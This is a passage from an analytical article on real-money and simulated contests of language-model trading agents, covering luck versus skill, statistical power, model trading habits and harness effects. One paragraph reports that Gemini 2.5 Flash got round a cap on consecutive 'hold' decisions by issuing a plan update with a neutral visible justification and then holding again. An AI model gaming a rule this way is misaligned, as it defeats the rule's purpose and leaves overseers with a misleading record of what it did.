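Choosing the comparison date after seeing the results makes a lucky success more likely. For a random walk without drift, the probability of reaching a high level at some point is about twice the probability of finishing at or above it. Ross's 10% would therefore become about 20% if a random trader could be judged at its best moment up to October 27. The chance of at least one success among six such traders would then be about 74%.

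The laboratory that ran the agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* made a similar mistake. It recalculated a p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong if only chance is at work) as new data came in. The value went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277, so the result would have passed a 5% test on the first and third readings but not on the second.

Nobody knows how a second copy of each model would have done in the real-money contests. The laboratory's experiments suggest that it could have done very differently. Agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, the researchers changed only an agent's schedule, moving it by 15 minutes. One pair of results was −$88 and +$21, and another was +$17 and −$38.

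Wang found an average gap of 5.2 points between runs of the same model, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points if the results are roughly normal. A researcher would need about 30 runs of each of two models to detect a true difference of 3 points between them four times out of five. Even then, the result would apply only to the period in which the models traded.

*Business Arena* (2026) has models compete in a simulated marketplace and scores them on their final net worth. It ran each model ten times, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in scores. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.89, and the average of ten had 0.94, where 1 would mean that only lasting differences between models affect the score. The same formula gives a reliability of about 0.63 for a single run.

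All of the runs took place in the same simulated world, and the paper notes that testing whether the ranking holds in other market conditions would require several worlds. Real-money contests have the same problem. Fifty copies of Qwen trading in October 2025 would have shown how consistently Qwen behaved, but all of their results would have depended on that month's crypto prices.

### Whether losses are better evidence than gains

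Most of the accounts lost money, but a trader without skill should lose money too, so the losses are not firmer evidence than the few gains. In perpetual futures, every dollar that a long position gains comes from a short position, so traders as a group break even before fees and lose money after them. A loss shows poor judgment only if it is larger than costs and bad luck would explain.

Volatility adds to the typical loss. An account that gains 10% and then loses 10% is down 1%. With swings of 10% a day for 17 days, the median account traded without skill would end about 8% down even without fees, while a few large gains would keep the average return near zero.

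The average loss in Season 1 was 28%, with a standard error of about 14 points if the six accounts were independent, which puts it two standard errors below zero. But Qwen and Gemini paid fees equal to 17% and 13% of their starting money. If fees averaged 15% across all six accounts, the remaining loss is 13 points, less than one standard error. So the Season 1 results do not show that the models chose trades worse than at random. Their positions probably overlapped, which weakens the evidence further.

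The losses on Kalshi are more conclusive. They averaged 24% and were close together, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Shared bad luck could have caused losses in all six accounts, but this is less plausible over 57 days of bets on many separate outcomes. The typical agent almost certainly lacked an edge large enough to cover its costs.

Its forecasts may still have been no worse than chance. The usual gap between bid and ask costs the buyer of a 50-cent contract 2% to 5% of the stake, compared with buying at the middle price. That alone would explain the average loss of about $5 per trade if the average trade was about $100 to $250.

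A loss over a short period is also weak evidence against skill. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 would lose money in about a third of 17-day contests.

Larger samples give better evidence that some agents lose more than costs would explain. The trading service in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* recorded a total loss of $217,000 between June 8 and July 26, 2026, with all fees restated at a common rate. Without fees, the loss was still $148,000, although the simulated accounts paid nothing for slippage or funding. About 78% of recent entries were long, so a falling market could explain part of the loss. In one week in August, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of people with accounts of similar size on the same exchange.

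To separate out market exposure in 91 simulated runs by six models, Wang compared each account's daily returns with those of four investment styles, such as holding the whole market or holding recent winners. The return that these styles didn't explain, called alpha, averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This suggests a small loss from the agents' choices, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

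None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, positive or negative. A single run was unlikely to have one, because its standard error was about 7.2 percentage points a year and only an alpha of around 14% a year would have been significant.

### What human records show

Human traders leave much longer records. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used every transaction on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average year, about 450,000 people bought and sold a share within the same day, and 277,000 of them did so on a substantial scale. About 20% of these larger traders beat the market after fees.

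To find out how much of this was skill, the researchers ranked the traders by their returns in one year and measured how each group did in the next. Only the top 4,000, less than 1% of all day traders, reliably earned profits after costs the next year. Profitable years were common, with about 55,000 winners among the larger traders, but most did not predict another profitable year.

The top 500 traders earned 0.38% a day after costs in the following year, while those who had lost money before lost 0.29% a day. Some short-term traders therefore have skill, and a study can detect it with enough traders, trades and years. The profitable traders did best in shares that were hard to value and around earnings announcements, which suggests they had better information or reacted faster.

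Language models' rankings have not stayed consistent over time. In Prediction Arena, the ranking largely reversed between phases. In the larger trading service, the correlation between agents' rankings in successive periods was 0.018, which is practically zero.

Across both seasons of Alpha Arena, eight of 38 accounts (21%) made a profit. The similarity to Taiwan's 20% is partly a coincidence, because the contests lasted about two weeks and had different trading costs. A trader with no skill and modest costs is more likely to be ahead after two weeks than after a year, so 21% is a worse result over the shorter period. Still, the comparison shows that a few profitable accounts are normal in a group that mostly lacks skill.

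Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019) found bleaker results in Brazil. *Day Trading for a Living?* followed everyone who began day trading in stock-index futures there between 2013 and 2015. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage. Another version of the paper reports that the most successful of them made an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, those figures give a t-statistic of about 2.1. The best of 32 traders with no skill and no trading costs would be expected to do as well, so even the top result may have been luck.

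Few traders are skilled, which makes it more likely that a good result came from luck. Suppose 1% of 10,000 trading agents have a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the rest have no edge and no costs. In a 17-day contest, about 11 of the 100 skilled agents would pass the 5% test, along with 495 of the 9,900 others. Only about 2% of the agents that passed would be skilled.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) warn that ranking investors on short records can also hide skill, because noise largely determines who ranks at the top. They instead used the full histories of US share funds between 1984 and 2006 to estimate each fund's alpha. They then ran 10,000 simulations with returns like those of the real funds, but with every true alpha set to zero. If the best real funds had beaten the best simulated ones, that would have shown that some managers had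 enough skill to cover their costs.

After costs, there was little sign of this. The funds together trailed comparable passive investments by about 1% a year, roughly the amount of their expenses. Before expenses, some managers added value and others reduced it, but the differences were small. Fewer than 16% of funds had a true alpha above 1.25% a year. With as much noise as in Wang's runs, a trading agent with an alpha of 1.25% a year would need about 90 years to pass a significance test at the 5% level.

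### A contest that could detect skill

In an adequate contest, the organizers would first choose the smallest edge worth detecting and then calculate how long the contest must run to detect it. The next table shows the length needed for an 80% chance of detecting a skilled model with a one-sided 5% test. The last column uses a stricter threshold because testing six models makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck.

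| True annual Sharpe ratio | One model, chosen in advance | Any of six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 2 | 19 months | 31 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 14 months |

Organisers could shorten these times by giving the models more independent bets. A trader who has a Sharpe ratio of 1 in each of ten unrelated markets, and divides the risk equally between them, has a combined ratio of about 3.2. A single model with that ratio would need a little over seven months. Six coins that rise and fall together offer little of this benefit. Prediction markets offer more, if the organisers limit the number of bets on the same outcome.

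The organisers should publish the closing date, the measure of success and the list of accounts before trading starts. If they want to be able to stop early, they should also set the dates of the interim checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one.

Every model should have several copies, and the trial should cover several periods. The two kinds of repetition reduce different sources of error:

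variance of a model's average result = period luck ÷ P + run luck ÷ (P × k)

P is the number of separate periods and k is the number of copies in each. Adding copies reduces only the second term, so ten copies in one month cannot replace ten months of trading. Most copies could trade simulated money at live prices, and one real-money account per model would be enough to check whether the simulator fills orders realistically.

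A random control should copy as much of the agent's behaviour as possible, including its fees, position sizes and holding times, and leave only the choice of asset or direction to chance. Wang did this 1,000 times, each time replacing every share an agent traded with a random one from the same sector, traded on the same day and in the same direction. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions on average, compared with the 50th expected without skill. Seven runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, when chance would put four or five in each.

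Judging each decision separately also makes better use of the data than judging only the final balance. Wang estimated the average five-day benefit of 9,101 purchases and sales at −0.10%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

*Can AI beat the market?*, an organiser's announcement of a 122-day public contest, describes a simpler control. The organiser simulated 20,000 random players for each asset, charged them the same fees as the contestants and fixed leverage at 1. A return below the resulting "luck ceiling" does not count as evidence of skill. But if the ceiling is set for a single player and hundreds of people enter, some could exceed it by luck.

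The contest also needs passive accounts that hold the same assets throughout, and at least one mechanical strategy. In Wang's test on 2026 data, a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. An owner has no reason to use an agent that makes money but trails the fund, unless the agent took much less risk.

Time is the hardest requirement to meet because developers replace their models so quickly. GPT-5.1 had replaced GPT-5 by the start of Season 1.5, less than three weeks after Season 1 ended. By the end of a 31-month trial, few people would still be using the models tested. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, researchers can see a model's preference for certain assets within a day, but they need weeks to measure its profits.

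## Whether each model has a trading style of its own

A contest of two or three weeks is too short to measure a model's skill, but it can show the model's habits, because every order is evidence of how it trades. In both seasons of Alpha Arena, models with identical instructions traded very differently. Some of these differences lasted from one season to the next, while others disappeared when the market and prompt changed.

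### The habits Nof1 recorded

Nof1 described the models' habits while Season 1 was still running, using the season's early trades and several trial runs from the weeks before.

| Habit | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely sold short | Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much more often |
| Position size | Qwen took the largest positions | GPT-5 and Gemini often took positions a fraction of that size |
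| Stated confidence | Qwen gave the highest scores | GPT-5 gave the lowest |
| Trade frequency | Gemini traded most | Grok 4 usually traded least |
| Distance to stop and target | Qwen set the narrowest | Grok 4 and DeepSeek usually set the widest |
| Positions held at once | Claude and Qwen usually had one or two | Some models had most or all of the six |

Several of these may be the same habit measured in different ways. For example, Qwen's high confidence scores and large positions may go together because the prompt linked them. The distance to the stop can also affect position size. A trader willing to lose $500 on a trade can hold $50,000 of a coin with a stop 1% away, but only $10,000 with a stop 5% away.

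Exit plans also affect how long a position lasts. If prices move at random, the expected time until a position reaches its stop or target is proportional to the product of their distances from the entry price, so doubling both distances makes the position last four times as long on average. This alone could explain why Grok 4 traded least and, in the trial runs, held its positions longest. Qwen's narrow exits should likewise have led to many brief trades, but it made only 43 because it spent most of Season 1 without a position, according to Sina.

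Qwen also gave high confidence scores from run to run, and GPT-5 gave low ones. The scores did not appear to be related to results, and the models' win rates in Season 1 were all similar.

The published log of Claude's account fits only part of Nof1's description. All of its positions on October 20 were long, but it held three instead of the usual one or two. Nof1 also noticed that in the trial runs Gemini often abandoned its exit plans and closed positions early, which may be part of why it traded so often.

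### What the prompt and data format changed

Nof1's early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the numbers in the opposite order, even when Nof1 explained the order in the prompt. A coin that had risen from $100 to $105 would appear to have fallen from $105 to $100. A model that tends to follow trends would sell it short, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the model tends to bet against rising prices. The error disappeared when Nof1 listed the oldest figures first.

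The prompts also used both "free collateral" and "available cash" to mean the same thing. Models sometimes guessed correctly and sometimes hesitated, until Nof1 defined the terms. In a trading record, this hesitation can look like caution.

Models also had trouble with their own instructions. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition containing the phrase "EMA20 reclaim" (apparently a return of the price above its moving average) and was later unsure how to apply it. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a 0.5% profit, but wrote the target as 4,477.47, only 0.3% higher. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated and kept the position instead of taking the profit.

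In another version of the harness, Nof1 limited its test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then used a separate command to update its trading plan, gave a neutral justification in the field that Nof1 could see, and went back to holding. This obeyed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. Counting decisions can therefore be a poor measure of behaviour, because the record would show a change of plan when the model had kept its position.

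Some of the risk-taking in Season 1 came from the prompt, which Nof1 had rewritten to encourage fewer, larger positions with leverage. All the models received this request, so it cannot fully explain the differences between them, but some may have followed it more closely than others. Qwen's 43 large trades matched the request well, while Gemini's 238 smaller ones did not, so a model's apparent appetite for risk could partly reflect how closely it followed the prompt.

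Evidence from outside the contest also suggests that the harness strongly influences how agents trade. In the trading service described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, users set their agent's risk tolerance on a scale from 1 to 5, and each extra level raised its leverage by about 0.4. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, even though 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July ran on the same Qwen model.

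The harness also influenced what the agents bought. It showed them a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded contracts. Agents chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was in a similar market situation but was not on the list. An agent that seems to favor fast-rising coins may just be choosing from the ones it is shown.

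An agent's design can also determine whether it buys or shorts. In the simulated trial by Qian and colleagues, four agent designs received the same information, yet on the first day two favoured short positions, one favoured buying and one tended to hold. HedgeFundAgent stayed short on Bitcoin throughout, despite mostly optimistic news. It was probably short on Tesla much of the time too, since it lost 29% while the share rose 47%. But it can't have stayed short on Ether throughout, because it gained 39.7% while Ether rose 18.6%, and a constant short position loses money when the price rises.

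### Which habits lasted into Season 1.5

Qwen made 43 trades in Season 1, or about 2.5 a day. In the Situational Awareness mode of Season 1.5, where each model could see its rivals' results, it made 1,418, or about 100 a day. The length of the contest cannot explain the increase, since Season 1.5 was three days shorter. The model version is also an unlikely cause, because Qwen3-Max competed in both seasons. The remaining possible causes are the market, the prompt, and the news, memory and rankings that came with the new harness, all of which Nof1 changed at once.

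Fees may have been a factor. Qwen's average position in Season 1 was about $43,000. At Hyperliquid's base rate, its 1,418 later trades would have cost about $55,000 in fees at that size, more than five times the account's starting balance. Qwen must have taken much smaller positions, paid much lower fees, or both. If its positions shrank, Qwen lost its two most noticeable Season 1 habits, trading rarely and taking large positions.

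Trade counts from Qwen's other three accounts would help narrow down the cause, because all four faced the same prices. If Qwen also made about 100 trades a day in the New Baseline mode, seeing its rivals' results was not the cause. Sina reports that Nof1 has archived every prompt and order from the season, so outsiders could check this.

Business Standard reported that Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in the same mode as Qwen. The two models had the same prompt, market and dates, so the ninefold difference came from the models themselves or from chance variation between runs. Chance is hard to rule out with one run of each, especially because the models had a memory in this season and an early decision to trade actively could have influenced many later ones. Grok 4.20's low count does fit with Grok 4's inactivity in Season 1, although the two are different versions.

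Frequent calls can turn a slight difference in behaviour into a large difference in trade counts. If the harness calls a model every three minutes, the model makes 480 decisions a day. A model that opens a position on 0.5% of calls will do so 2.4 times a day, while one that opens a position on 2% of calls will do so almost ten times. In *AlphaForgeBench*, models wrote their strategies as code, and the code made the trades. The number of trades was very similar across models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, even though their returns differed clearly. This suggests that much of the difference in trade frequency arises when a model has to decide repeatedly.

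Preferences for direction and leverage were more persistent. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said that in Season 1.5 Claude tended to go long, Gemini would also go short, and Qwen readily used high leverage. This matches Season 1, despite the new market and prompt. Claude and Qwen were the same versions in both seasons, but Gemini was newer in Season 1.5. This pattern is the best real-money evidence that models have their own trading style, but it comes from the founder's summary, not from published figures for each account.

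Claude's preference for buying may be an extreme case of a common tendency. *AgenticAITA* (2026) tested a crypto trading system that used one language model, and 90.4% of the system's signals were to buy. The paper attributes this to a general optimism in how language models reason about finance, but notes that the bias may be specific to the model it used. In the larger trading service, about 78% of the positions that agents opened were long, compared with 60% for human traders on the same exchange. Most of those agents ran on Qwen, so the tendency is not unique to Claude.

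### How style alone can produce a ranking

For a trader without an edge, the return over a contest is roughly:

return ≈ average exposure × market move − turnover × fee rate

Chance raises or lowers the result, but a model's habits determine its average exposure and its turnover (the total value of all orders divided by the value of the account).

Suppose two traders each start with $10,000. The quiet one buys $15,000 worth of a coin on the first day and sells it on the last. The busy one keeps a short position of about $5,000, but closes and reopens it ten times a day for 14 days. That makes 140 trades, each with an opening and a closing order worth about half the account, for a total turnover of about 140 times the account. Both traders pay Hyperliquid's current base rate of 0.045% on each order.

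| | Quiet trader, long | Busy trader, short |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Turnover | 3 | 140 |
| Fees, as a share of the account | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| Return if the market rises 8% | +11.9% | −10.3% |
| Return if the market falls 8% | −12.1% | −2.3% |

The quiet trader finishes 22 percentage points ahead in the fortnight when the market rises, and the busy trader finishes almost 10 points ahead in the fortnight when it falls, though neither can predict prices. The quiet trader finishes ahead unless the market falls by more than about 3.1%. The busy trader makes a profit only if the market falls by more than 12.6%. Funding payments would change these results by less than a percentage point.

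The ranking also depends on the fee schedule. Hyperliquid charges only 0.015% for orders that wait on the exchange until another trader accepts them. If all the busy trader's orders went through this way, its fees would drop to 2.1% and it would make 1.9% in the falling fortnight. Immediate orders for some contracts that outside companies list on the exchange have even lower fees, between 0.0045% and 0.009%. The same trading habits can therefore do well in one contest and badly in another just because the fees differ.

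Anyone could apply the formula to the public trading records from Season 1 to calculate how much of each account's return came from exposure and fees. The rest of the return would still reflect both skill and luck, but comparing the models on it would be fairer than comparing their final balances.

### Controlled tests of risk-taking

In an experiment, researchers can give a model the same choice many times and change one detail. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models, four of which had traded in Alpha Arena: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models steered a drone through uncertain winds, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money between assets with low, medium and high volatility. They completed each task 100 times, each time rating the danger from 0 to 100 and making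 a decision. The researchers measured how boldly each model acted at a given level of perceived danger.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Chance is a poor explanation for the agreement among the five, even though leaving out the model that does not fit makes it look stronger. If the rankings were random, removing one of the six models would leave the other five in the same order in all three tasks at most about once in 2,400 times.

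However, the consistent trait may be a habit of giving high danger ratings rather than boldness. A model with that habit would appear bold in every task even if its decisions were ordinary. Qwen's confidence scores in Alpha Arena were similar, in that a habit of choosing high or low numbers was easy to mistake for a judgment.

Language models also differ consistently in how they play poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models played 30 sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. Against its own copies, GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of its hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played roughly 18% to 23%. Four models kept much the same style when they played each other, but GPT-5.4, the boldest, became bolder, and Gemini, the most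 cautious, became more cautious.

These results are almost the reverse of those in Alpha Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro traded most and GPT-5 gave the lowest confidence scores. Either the newer versions behave differently or caution in poker does not carry over to trading. In both cases, knowing a model's family helps little in predicting how its next version will trade.

The prompt can change risk-taking more than the choice of model does. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) prompted GPT, Gemini and Llama models with different risk appetites and scored the resulting investor profiles. The risk scores rose from about 10 with the most cautious appetite to between 34 and 39 with the boldest. With the same appetite, the three models were never more than 5 points apart. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also found that prompts shifted the risk preferences of all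 the models it tested, though the effect was less orderly in models trained to reason at length.

Changing the rules of a game can also widen the differences between models. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six older models $100 each to play a slot machine that lost them 10% of each bet on average. With bets fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could choose bets between $5 and $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

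The freedom to change the bet after a loss mattered most. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the bet it chose at the start, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet each round, up to the same maximum. Much of the increase came from playing longer, since the model usually stopped after its first loss when the bet was fixed.

In a second game, asking the models to set their own profit goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%, and the models often raised their goals as they played. Telling them to maximise the final balance did not have this effect. Alpha Arena also lets models choose the size of each new position and requires them to set a profit target for it. The comparison is limited because these targets apply to single positions and the models in Season 1 could not see their past losses.

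In simple gambles, the newest models come closer than an older one to choosing whichever option pays more on average. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. They recorded the amount at which each model switched to the guaranteed payment. On their scale, a model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff switches at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 was more cautious and switched at 7.57, while GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

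The researchers then reworded the question in 68 ways that should not have mattered. With the most extreme fifth of the results excluded, the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not change, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash barely did. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by up to 0.9 tokens, and by almost 1.5 depending on whether the model saw the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time. The paper calls Claude the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so Claude's higher figures mean it was the least stable.

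Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. They can do this only when the prompt gives the odds. Nobody can tell a trading agent the probability that Bitcoin will rise, so stable answers in these gambles do not guarantee stable trading. In more realistic scenarios where the prompt did not make clear which goal had priority, the models' choices again depended on the wording.

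Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol also became more cautious as the stakes rose. When the average payoff increased from $10 to $10 million, the lowest guaranteed amount that Claude and Gemini would accept instead of a gamble fell from about 5% below the gamble's average to about 15% below it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from equal to the gamble's average to about 8% below it. A model's behaviour with $10,000 may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do with a large fund.

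Some models also chose differently depending on whose tokens they were. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a person, and Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. Nof1's prompt called the account "your account", and some models might have traded more cautiously if told that the money belonged to a person.

### Persistent habits and token bias

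Ross accepts that the models in Season 1 had distinct trading patterns, but suspects that these patterns reflect only "token bias". A language model writes by choosing one token of text after another according to their probabilities. Whatever the market is doing, one model may be more likely to write "buy" than "sell", or to choose a leverage of 20 rather than 5. Nof1 emphasises that the habits recurred across its trial runs and suggests that they come from differences in the models' objectives, alignment and sampling (how the software uses the probabilities to pick each token).

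Consistent behavior across runs cannot settle the disagreement, because a token bias would also recur in every run with the same wording. Claude went long and Qwen used high leverage in both seasons, even though Nof1 changed the prompt in between, which is some evidence against a bias tied to one exact prompt. But a tendency to write "buy" could easily persist after that change.

A better test would turn the price chart upside down, so that every rise becomes an equal fall. A model that follows trends should then reverse its positions. If it goes long on both charts, it has a preference for buying that does not depend on the prices. Researchers could also replace "buy" and "sell" with neutral labels and swap them at random. Mikaelson and colleagues changed which option came first in the token gambles. This had no effect on three of the four newest models but moved Claude Opus 5's switching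 point by almost a full token.

Some habits may be easy to change. Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by language models, says the models have "personalities" that need managing. He told Business Standard that telling a model it is showing a bias can improve its results.

A model can also have a trading style without making consistent individual trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes an experiment in which models chose a trade three times in each of 280 recorded market situations. Claude Fable 5 changed the contract or the direction between attempts in 35% of the situations, while two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes made no measurable difference to the quality of the choices, which was close to chance for all three models. A model that picks a different coin almost every time may still lean towards buying or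 high leverage on average.

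## Whether the models or their set-up explain the losses

A trader without an edge loses roughly what it pays in trading costs, which is enough to explain most of the contest losses. It is less clear why the models had no edge. Jay Azhang of Nof1 blames the set-up and says a language model needs sophisticated software and data around it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, thinks the methods that work are secret and therefore missing from training data. The models, which date from 2025 and early 2026, may also have been too weak, in which case newer ones would do better.

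### Better software and data

Azhang told Bloomberg, in an article that Business Standard republished, that a model has no chance of making money without "a very sophisticated harness and scaffolding and data platform". He thinks models are good at research and at finding the right tools, but bad at judging how much analyst ratings, insider transactions, shifts in sentiment and other influences matter to a share price. They also mistime their trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often.

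Software could correct some of these faults. Suppose a model wins 55 of 100 even-money bets and stakes the same fraction f of its account each time:

final account ÷ starting account = (1 + f)⁵⁵ × (1 − f)⁴⁵

The account grows by 65% with stakes of 10%, loses 1% with stakes of 20%, and loses 80% with stakes of 30%. A harness that capped the stakes at 10% would make this model profitable without improving its forecasts. But if a model wins only half of its even-money bets, no stake gives it an expected profit.

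The available evidence suggests that bad sizing and high costs were not the main problem, because the models' choices don't look good even when both are set aside. The trading service in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* still lost money before fees, and Wang found no measurable benefit over five days from the shares his agents bought and sold. A better sizing rule would have reduced the losses of such agents but would not have given them an edge.

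A harness can also improve forecasts by supplying better information. Nof1 added news and a memory in Season 1.5, but most accounts lost money. The agents in Prediction Arena could search the web, but all six on Kalshi lost money. Public news was therefore not enough to make most of them profitable, probably because other traders had read it too.

The contests can't test Jim Moran's view that the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, because they gave the agents neither a fund's private research nor its trade execution. Even if an agent made money inside a fund, the profit might come from the fund's research. To find out, the fund would have to compare the agent with a simple rule that trades on the same research. Moran has a background in this business as a co-founder of YipitData, which sells alternative data (information from sources other than company accounts and market prices,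 such as card payments).

More elaborate harnesses do not always trade better. In the trial by Qian and colleagues, a single agent with a memory did better on Tesla than a design that imitated a trading firm, with analysts and debates, or one with 16 sub-agents. Tesla's price was rising, so the single agent may have done better only because it was more likely to buy.

Sina reports that in Nof1's internal tests, small changes to the wording of the prompt also caused large shifts in how often the models traded, in which direction, and how large their positions were. This supports Azhang's view that the set-up shapes the results, but it also suggests that the models had no settled judgment that a better set-up could bring out. This sensitivity to wording also creates a risk for developers, because anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that made money by luck.

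Prompting has not removed the models' reasoning errors either. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's market regulator, tested stock market predictions from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity using a naive question, a structured one and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The failures it describes include financial misconceptions, errors carried over from one step to the next and reliance on outdated information. A live data feed could fix the outdated information, but the misconceptions are a problem with the model.

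The blog harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, summarises a 2026 paper by Ye and colleagues that recommends using language models only to extract information from news, company filings and transcripts. Separate quantitative models would make the forecasts, and other software would handle risk, position sizes and execution. The language model would then do only the work that Azhang says it does well. A profit from this design would not show that language models can trade, because other software would be making the trading decisions.

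### Nof1's interest in the answer

Nof1 has a commercial reason to argue that general-purpose models need specialised tools, because it is developing its own models for financial markets. In May 2026 it raised $15 million in a round led by SUI Group and the hedge fund Karatage, and AlleyWatch (2026) puts its total funding since 2023 at $25 million. After Season 2 it plans to launch a consumer platform built on its models, with what SUI Group calls the first coding agents for markets. SUI Group, which invested $3 million, also hopes to use the models to earn a return on its own reserves.

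The two lead investors, Karatage and SUI Group, are closely connected. Karatage owns 5.63% of SUI Group, and its two founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. Although SUI Group says its independent directors approved the deal unanimously, the two firms' investments are not separate endorsements of Nof1's approach.

According to SUI Group's press release, Alpha Arena "validated" Nof1's thesis that today's leading models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade effectively. The losses are consistent with that thesis, but they are equally consistent with specially trained models losing money too. To support the thesis, Nof1 would have to run a specialised model and a general one in the same harness over the same periods, and show that the specialised one did better.

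Season 2 could provide part of this comparison if general models take part, but Nof1 would then be both organiser and contestant, so outsiders would need to check its work. Sina reports that Nof1 has open-sourced the software that ran its agents, which makes its work easier to check than that of many organisers. Sina also reports that Nof1 plans to test how access to company results, news and alternative data changes a model's behaviour.

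Azhang's view is more than salesmanship, since he also says that handing a model money and letting it trade alone is "not a thing yet". Nof1 is holding back its consumer platform until Season 2 ends, which is consistent with his statement.

### Methods missing from the training data

Izydorczyk, who now works at NX1 Capital, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a post on his blog magis, that the results of public trading bots are so far indistinguishable from random. He suggests that the nearest professional equivalent is medium-term statistical arbitrage, in which funds predict price movements over minutes, hours or days. The successful funds have built separate processes for finding signals, combining positions into a portfolio and analysing trading costs, and a person can spend a whole career on one of these.

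A prompt that tells a model to trade specifies almost none of this. A coding agent can fill such gaps from public examples when it writes ordinary software. Izydorczyk argues that it often can't in trading because many practical techniques were never published, so the person writing the prompt has to supply them.

An article on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers argues that the critical question, "who pays you and why?", barely appears in training data. For example, an index fund that has to buy a share on a fixed date may pay slightly too much for it, and a trader who understands this can sell to the fund at a profit. Most online writing about trading instead treats a pattern in past prices as an edge, and models repeat this with great confidence. The article adds that better training data would solve only part of the problem, because the rest comes from how the models work.

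The models in Alpha Arena reasoned mainly about standard indicators such as the RSI. That seems to fit this account, but it is weak evidence about what they had learned in training, because the Season 1 harness gave them little besides those indicators.

Not knowing hedge funds' secret methods also can't explain why the agents did worse than ordinary people. In the August week covered by *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, people with accounts of similar size made money far more often than the agents, and few of those people are likely to have known such methods. But one week is a small sample, and the agents' strong preference for buying may account for much of the difference.

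Knowing every published method might not be enough either. Trading signals tend to weaken after publication as more people use them, and language models may speed this up, according to a second article from Interactive Brokers. Much model-assisted research starts from the same public prices, company accounts and familiar indicators. The resulting strategies can have different code but rely on the same economic idea, so their users compete for the same profit.

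A direct test would give all the agents the same data but only some of them the written procedures of a successful fund. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and a fund with valuable procedures has little reason to take part.

Izydorczyk does not think the gap has to last. He thinks it is very possible that AI agents could replicate the entire process, and he expects quantitative funds to be slow to adopt radically new approaches. He cites alternative data, which funds run by human stock pickers adopted faster than quantitative funds. The quantitative funds worried about short histories and whether each figure had been available on its stated date, while the stock pickers ignored these problems and found practical ways to use the data.

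He also expects anyone whose agents start to work to keep quiet, because trading pays better than attracting followers online. That makes the public record hard to interpret, since people would stay silent whether their agents failed or succeeded. Secrecy can't explain the poor results in Alpha Arena, however, because Nof1 published every account's result. Funds that want outside investors also have a strong reason to advertise good returns.

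### Newer models

Many of the models in the contests are now out of date. Doug Clinton of Intelligent Alpha says models tend to get better at predicting company earnings with every release. Bloomberg's May 2026 article concludes that no one yet knows whether models will also get better at trading.

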